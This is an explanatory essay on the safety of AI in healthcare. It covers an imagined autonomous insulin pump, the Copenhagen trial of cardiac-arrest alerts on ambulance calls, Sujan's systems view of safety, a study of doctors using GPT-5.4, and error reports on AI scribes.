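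The member of the education staff gave an example of how hard it is to decide when the pump should call for help. The plan is to give one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, and the regime allows up to four. The pump reaches four, but after 15 minutes the blood sugar is still 25, which is very high. If nobody has decided in advance whether the pump should go up to six, eight or twelve before calling for help, it could act outside the guidelines, which was the hazard in the bow-tie analysis.

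The obvious person to call is the patient's own nurse, who may be on a break or helping in an emergency. A colleague covering for them can come quickly but knows the patient less well. A doctor can change the treatment but may be on another ward.

A clinician who takes over from the pump needs more information than an alarm gives. In Sujan and colleagues' example, the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar, sounds an alarm, puts an alert on the electronic record and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason for the alert, how much insulin the pump has given and what it predicts will happen next. A text message might be better for a doctor who is too far away to hear the alarm.

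This is a sensible design, but the example assumes that the nurse responds. A designer also has to decide what the pump does if nobody answers. It could call somebody else, but in the meantime it has to keep the infusion rate the same, change it or stop the infusion. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so a cautious reduction might be reasonable. But reducing noradrenaline, which keeps up a patient's blood pressure, could be fatal, so each drug would need its own fallback.

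### Trust, skills and blame

Many of the people interviewed in 2019 were positive about AI, but their trust sometimes had little to do with the pump. One patient said people tend to accept a change if the NHS says it is okay. Such trust would help a hospital introduce a bad pump as easily as a good one. All four patients valued the company of nurses, and one would "feel lost a bit" with only machines, even knowing they were doing a good job.

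Staff wanted to be able to override the pump and to know what it was doing. Some feared that colleagues would come to rely on it uncritically, a tendency called automation bias. Sujan and colleagues give the example of a pump that has successfully treated patients with sepsis before but doesn't recognise that the next patient needs tighter control of blood sugar. In the example, the pump explains its decisions, and a clinician trained in its weaknesses spots the problem.

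Their own evidence suggests that training may not be enough. They cite a study of drivers who were taught the limits of an autonomous car. Within a week, the drivers were relying on the car and spending most of their time reading or on their phones. Nurses might be more careful with patients than these drivers were on the road, but a hospital would be unwise to depend on that.

Interviewees also worried that staff would lose skills they would need if the pump failed. Sujan's chapter reports that the unit had already noticed a decline in manual dose calculation after it introduced smart pumps, which do the calculation automatically.

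Several people thought an autonomous pump would make incidents easier to investigate because it would log everything it did. Others asked who would get the blame. One developer expected clinicians to be held responsible unless they could prove otherwise. A nurse imagined a patient dying because a pump had stopped giving noradrenaline, and wondered whether "the pump didn't tell me" would be a good enough answer at an inquest. "It's my pin number, it's still my patient," the nurse said, referring to a nurse's professional registration. The fear is reasonable, because it is unfair to hold nurses as responsible as before if automation makes it harder for them to know what is happening.

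Developers and regulators were more relaxed about safety rules. One interviewee estimated that about 80% of what manufacturers already do for medical devices would apply to AI. A device that keeps learning after a regulator has approved it is the hard case. A manufacturer could freeze the algorithm and release tested updates, or agree in advance with the regulator how far the algorithm may change.

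Interviews like these are good for finding problems that a designer might miss, but they can't show how common the worries are or how people would behave with a real pump. The participants discussed a single imaginary case, all of them were in the UK, and the pandemic may have changed their attitudes since.

### Designing for the way staff work

The University of York lists six recommendations from the project. They include training staff in the limits of AI while maintaining their clinical skills, considering new specialist roles, and analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway. For insulin, that pathway would run from the first order to the monitoring of the patient afterwards.

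An autonomous pump would replace the second nurse's check, and a test of the pump alone might show that it checks more reliably. But according to Sujan's chapter, the check is often also a chance for teaching and discussion. Furniss and colleagues write that nurses checking together can also see how a colleague is coping. A hospital could lose these benefits even if the pump worked correctly.

The project also recommends designing for performance variability, which means leaving staff room to adapt. Sujan and colleagues describe a nurse who realises that a patient will need insulin that hasn't been prescribed. The nurse finds the doctor, who gives a verbal order. The pump normally requires an electronic order, but it lets the nurse override that requirement and then reminds the doctor to complete the paperwork.

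This is much better than a pump that simply blocks the infusion. But a nurse could use the same override just to save time, and the FRAM study is less helpful here. Furniss and colleagues chose not to divide variability into wanted and unwanted, which helped them understand why nurses do what they do. A designer has to make that division, because the pump must either allow the infusion or block it. As a starting point, the override could follow the unit's rule for verbal orders, which two nurses are supposed to hear if the drug is high-risk, while one is enough if it is low-risk.

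## AI in ambulance calls and the claim that safety belongs to the whole system

The second example in Sujan's chapter of Le Coze and Antonsen's book, unlike the imaginary infusion pump, is software that an ambulance service has used on real emergency calls. It monitors the conversation and alerts the call handler to signs of a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood.

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can send an ambulance and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Each minute's delay before a defibrillator shocks the heart cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. Sujan's chapter cites evidence that call handlers miss about a quarter of arrests. Interviews with ambulance staff suggest this happens because callers panic, lose their phone signal or can't accept what is happening to a relative. Call handlers try to calm them, listen for the patient's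 breathing in the background, and rephrase questions, for example by asking whether the patient is gulping for air like a fish.

### The Copenhagen trial

The Danish company Corti developed the software. In recordings of past calls, it identified 84.1% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers had recognised 72.5%, according to *A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems*. It also raised slightly more false alarms than the dispatchers did.

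Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the model on live calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. It processed 169,049 calls, and every second it estimated the probability of an arrest from the conversation so far. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. Dispatchers saw an alert on the main screen in one group, and the system suppressed the alert in the other. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

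The researchers then removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups.

The software flagged 85.0% of all the cardiac arrests in the live calls it analysed, almost the same share as in the recordings, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But showing dispatchers its alerts made little difference to how many arrests they recognised.

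The trial was not decisive, though, and a small benefit from the alerts is quite possible. It counted only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help, so the alerts could add at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, which was more than the alerts could add. A rough calculation from their counts suggests the true effect was between 2 points worse and 7 points better.

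### How a good detector can make little difference

As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives calls about 1,000 cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognise 750 by themselves, and the model flags 160 of the 250 they miss. With the same software, dispatchers would recognise 910 arrests (91%) if they acted on all 160 flags, but only 790 (79%) if they acted on a quarter of them.

Dispatchers could have a good reason to ignore the alerts. If the model gives a false alert on 3% of the 99,000 other calls, it produces 2,970 false alerts. When a call doesn't sound like a cardiac arrest to the dispatcher, only about one alert in twenty would then be a real arrest.

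The real figures from Copenhagen are similar. More than 80% of the alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Acting on a quarter of the useful alerts is also realistic. The dispatchers who saw alerts missed 22 arrests, and they would have missed about 30 at the rate of the group that saw none.

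Whether 28 ambulances is too many depends on the rest of the service. In Copenhagen it would have meant 2.7% more urgent dispatches, which may be manageable. A service whose ambulances are queuing outside hospitals, like those in Sujan's earlier fieldwork, may have none to spare. This is a good argument for his approach, since nobody can choose a sensible alert threshold by looking at the model alone.

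### Sujan's ambulance study in Wales

In his chapter, Sujan treats the trial as a reason to consider the wider system. But Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* that the trial didn't investigate why the alerts had so little effect. They suggest that dispatchers may have lost confidence because of the false alarms, or that Copenhagen's dispatchers may already have been too good to improve much. Blomberg and colleagues thought dispatchers needed more training, but also wanted a model with fewer false alarms.

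The 2022 paper is the protocol for ASSIST, Sujan's own study at the Welsh Ambulance Service. The team planned to interview 15 to 20 staff and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They would test the software in a simulation, not on live calls. Few people report cardiac arrests in Welsh, so there was little data for training the model, but the safety case would still have to show that the model could handle those calls. Two of the protocol's authors worked for Corti, which gave the team access to the development process but made the study less independent.

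The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the interviews are finished and the safety case has been started. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) describes the project's negotiations over the legal basis for sharing data and who would control it. Neither reports whether call handlers recognised more cardiac arrests with the software. Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (July 2026) includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

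### The general claim

Sujan ends his chapter by calling for "a systems approach that considers AI as part of the wider health system". In the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare*, he writes that the technology "must be right, not just in isolation" but also in a complicated hospital.

Sujan's argument rests on two premises that the infusion pump illustrated: automation changes people's work instead of removing them from it, and the results of care come from the whole sociotechnical system. He also argues that most evaluations of medical AI don't capture these effects, because they test a narrow task on past data and the developer often runs them. If he is right, testing a model alone can't show that it will be safe to use.

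*Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper that Sujan led for the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, gives the example of software built by researchers at Google Health. The software detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists. When clinics in Thailand adopted it, the lighting in some rooms spoiled the photographs, and the software rejected many images that human readers could still use. Staff spent time retaking them, patients waited longer, and some went to specialists unnecessarily. A slow internet connection could hold up a whole clinic.

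In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) write that "portraying safety as an inherent property of the technology itself is misleading", because AI is only a collection of 0s and 1s until somebody uses it in a clinical setting.

The Copenhagen trial and the Thai clinics support the weaker claim that good performance in isolation isn't enough. The stronger claim seems overstated. A medicine does nothing until somebody takes it, but it still makes sense to call some medicines more toxic than others. Similarly, a model that can't understand certain accents is a hazard in any call centre whose callers have them. Habli and colleagues use this example and agree that strong performance is necessary for safe use, so in practice they probably don't disagree much with people who want better models.

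### The eight principles

*Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Pool and Salmon, 2022) summarises the white paper's eight principles. They cover situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, human–AI teaming, training, relationships between people, and ethical issues such as privacy and fairness. They are more a list of topics to consider than a standard that a product can pass or fail. Under the workload principle, for example, developers should assess whether AI adds to people's work, but there is no set limit on how much it may add.

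The advice on automation bias is to use explanation and training to stop people relying uncritically on AI. The Copenhagen dispatchers had the opposite problem and ignored some correct alerts. In his chapter, Sujan asks whether call handlers will disregard the AI or rely on it too much. But a remedy for one problem may make the other worse. If a manager keeps reminding dispatchers that most alerts are false, they may ignore more of the correct ones.

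Developers often treat an explanation as a detailed account of how an algorithm reached its answer. Sujan, Pool and Salmon would prefer a dialogue in which people can question the AI, partly because a patient and a doctor need different explanations. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the Copenhagen software offered neither a detailed account nor a dialogue. A dialogue would suit a doctor considering a diagnosis, but it seems impractical for a dispatcher during a cardiac arrest. The alerts came only about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves, so a conversation with the software could easily use up the time it saved. A few words on the screen, such as "caller describes gasping", might work better, and dispatchers could question the model afterwards in training.

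Under the teaming principle, AI may be "more like a new team member than just a new tool". People and AI would need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's roles, and a structured way to hand over control, like the one Sujan's group wanted for the infusion pump. Two years later, Habli and colleagues warned that people overestimate AI when they talk about what it "thinks". The two positions are barely compatible, because a designer who presents software as a colleague will probably encourage people to overestimate it.

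### Questions for the sales team

Habli and colleagues imagine a company trying to sell a hospital an AI system that recognises deteriorating patients. The system has regulatory approval and published papers, and the company offers a first-year discount and promises that clinicians will make the final decision. Habli and colleagues want clinicians to replace three common questions with better ones.

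The first change is to ask how AI can augment people's work instead of how it can replace them. A designer who started with the call handlers' difficulties might build software that cleans up a bad phone line or makes slurred speech clearer. The idea is attractive, but the paper has no evidence that it would help call handlers recognise more cardiac arrests.

Corti's marketing piece *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales* credits the technology with the potential to reduce undetected cardiac arrests by more than 40%. The figure probably comes from the recorded calls, where dispatchers missed 27.5% of arrests and the model missed 15.9%, or 42% fewer. That compares the model with dispatchers, but Corti was selling it as an assistant for them. A hospital or ambulance service needs to know how many arrests dispatchers miss when they use it.

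Clinicians should also ask whether the use of the AI is safe, not just the AI itself. In the hospital example, existing systems identify many deteriorating patients, but staff don't always escalate their treatment. A more accurate alarm wouldn't fix that. The authors also advise looking beyond average accuracy to how the AI performs in unusual cases and for patients poorly represented in the training data, and checking whether its performance gets worse over time.

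The last change is to ask how people and AI can make decisions safely together, instead of how to put a human in the loop. NHS guidance requires a human to take the final decision, so clinicians can either check everything, and lose much of the time that AI was supposed to save, or trust the system and risk being blamed when it is wrong. One alternative is "decision referral", in which the AI decides the cases where it is very certain and clinicians decide the rest. Nobody rechecks the AI's decisions, so its developers have to show that it is safe in the cases it decides. This is the paper's best suggestion, and it is surprisingly close to the substitution that the paper criticises.

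### Faults in the model itself

The invented ambulance service helps show how much the system view explains. If dispatchers act on a quarter of the useful flags, they still miss 210 arrests. The model flagged 120 of these, and better training or a better screen might help dispatchers act on those alerts. It never flagged the other 90, so acting on every alert wouldn't save those patients. A better model might, and if it also raised fewer false alarms, dispatchers would have more reason to trust it.

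The CIEHF white paper, one of Sujan's own sources, cites an independent test that found a widely used sepsis prediction model was significantly less accurate than its internal validation had suggested. The researchers could find this fault in the model by testing it on new data, without studying how nurses used it.

Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) lists bias, declining performance and invented content alongside clinicians' overreliance on AI. It seems sensible to separate faults in the model from problems in how people use it. A hospital can check the model first, reject it if it is bad, and otherwise study the workflow before relying on it.

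### Doctors working with language models

Sujan's examples are narrow tools that raise an alert or adjust a dose. Habli and colleagues mention large language models, which can answer almost any medical question in ordinary prose, only as systems tested on medical exams. *The Necessity of Systems Thinking in the Era of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Shojaati, 2026) extends the whole-system view of safety to AI agents that plan and act for themselves.

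The best test so far is in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which now includes a randomised study from April 2026. The researchers built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and experts rated how much each possible action would help or harm the patient. Then 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases, using conventional resources for two, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the last two.

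The doctors did better with AI, but many AI systems alone scored higher than the doctors using AI. Doctors often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions, and those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's answers.

Some of this evidence supports Sujan. As in Copenhagen, people lost much of the benefit of a good model by ignoring its correct advice, and nobody could have predicted the team's score from the model's score alone. The combined plans also suggest that doctors and AI have different strengths.

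But the study also counts against the idea that AI should mainly augment clinicians. If AI alone writes a better plan than a doctor with AI, the doctor's involvement may be making care worse. Decision referral, which leaves the difficult cases to clinicians, only partly solves this, because the study used questions that doctors had found difficult enough to send to a specialist. Sujan's chapter, the eight principles and the 2024 paper do not address what a hospital should do if AI is better at the difficult cases too.

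The study doesn't show that patients would be safer without doctors. The cases were written summaries, whereas a doctor in a clinic can look at the patient and ask questions. An automated grader scored the plans and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, which may have penalised busy doctors who write briefly. Still, the result is strong enough that a hospital shouldn't assume giving a clinician the final say makes a decision safer.

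Wu and colleagues also found that, when no doctor was involved, the best AI system gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst. A hospital could therefore avoid a lot of risk by choosing a better model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Omissions are hard for a clinician to catch because an incomplete answer can look complete.

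### Feedback on AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed doctors' feedback on one such product at a large American hospital system. The study covered 50,123 consultations, but the 467 written comments came from only 55 of the 470 doctors. Of the comments related to safety, 18.5% were about medication errors, such as wrong names or doses. Other comments described invented diagnoses and statements attributed to the wrong person.

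These figures don't show how often scribes make mistakes. One sleep specialist apparently wrote enough comments to create a category of errors, and many doctors probably corrected mistakes without reporting them. Ordinary hospital incident reports have the same limitations. In a separate survey, some doctors said that the scribes let them pay more attention to patients and prevented the slips they made when typing and listening at once. Others complained about how much editing the notes needed.

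An invented diagnosis is a fault in the model, and the developer should fix it. Whether it harms anyone depends on what happens next. A doctor with time to read the note may delete the diagnosis, but one who is running late may sign the note with the error still in it. Other staff may then treat the diagnosis as part of the patient's history, and an infusion pump that takes its information from the record may use it too.
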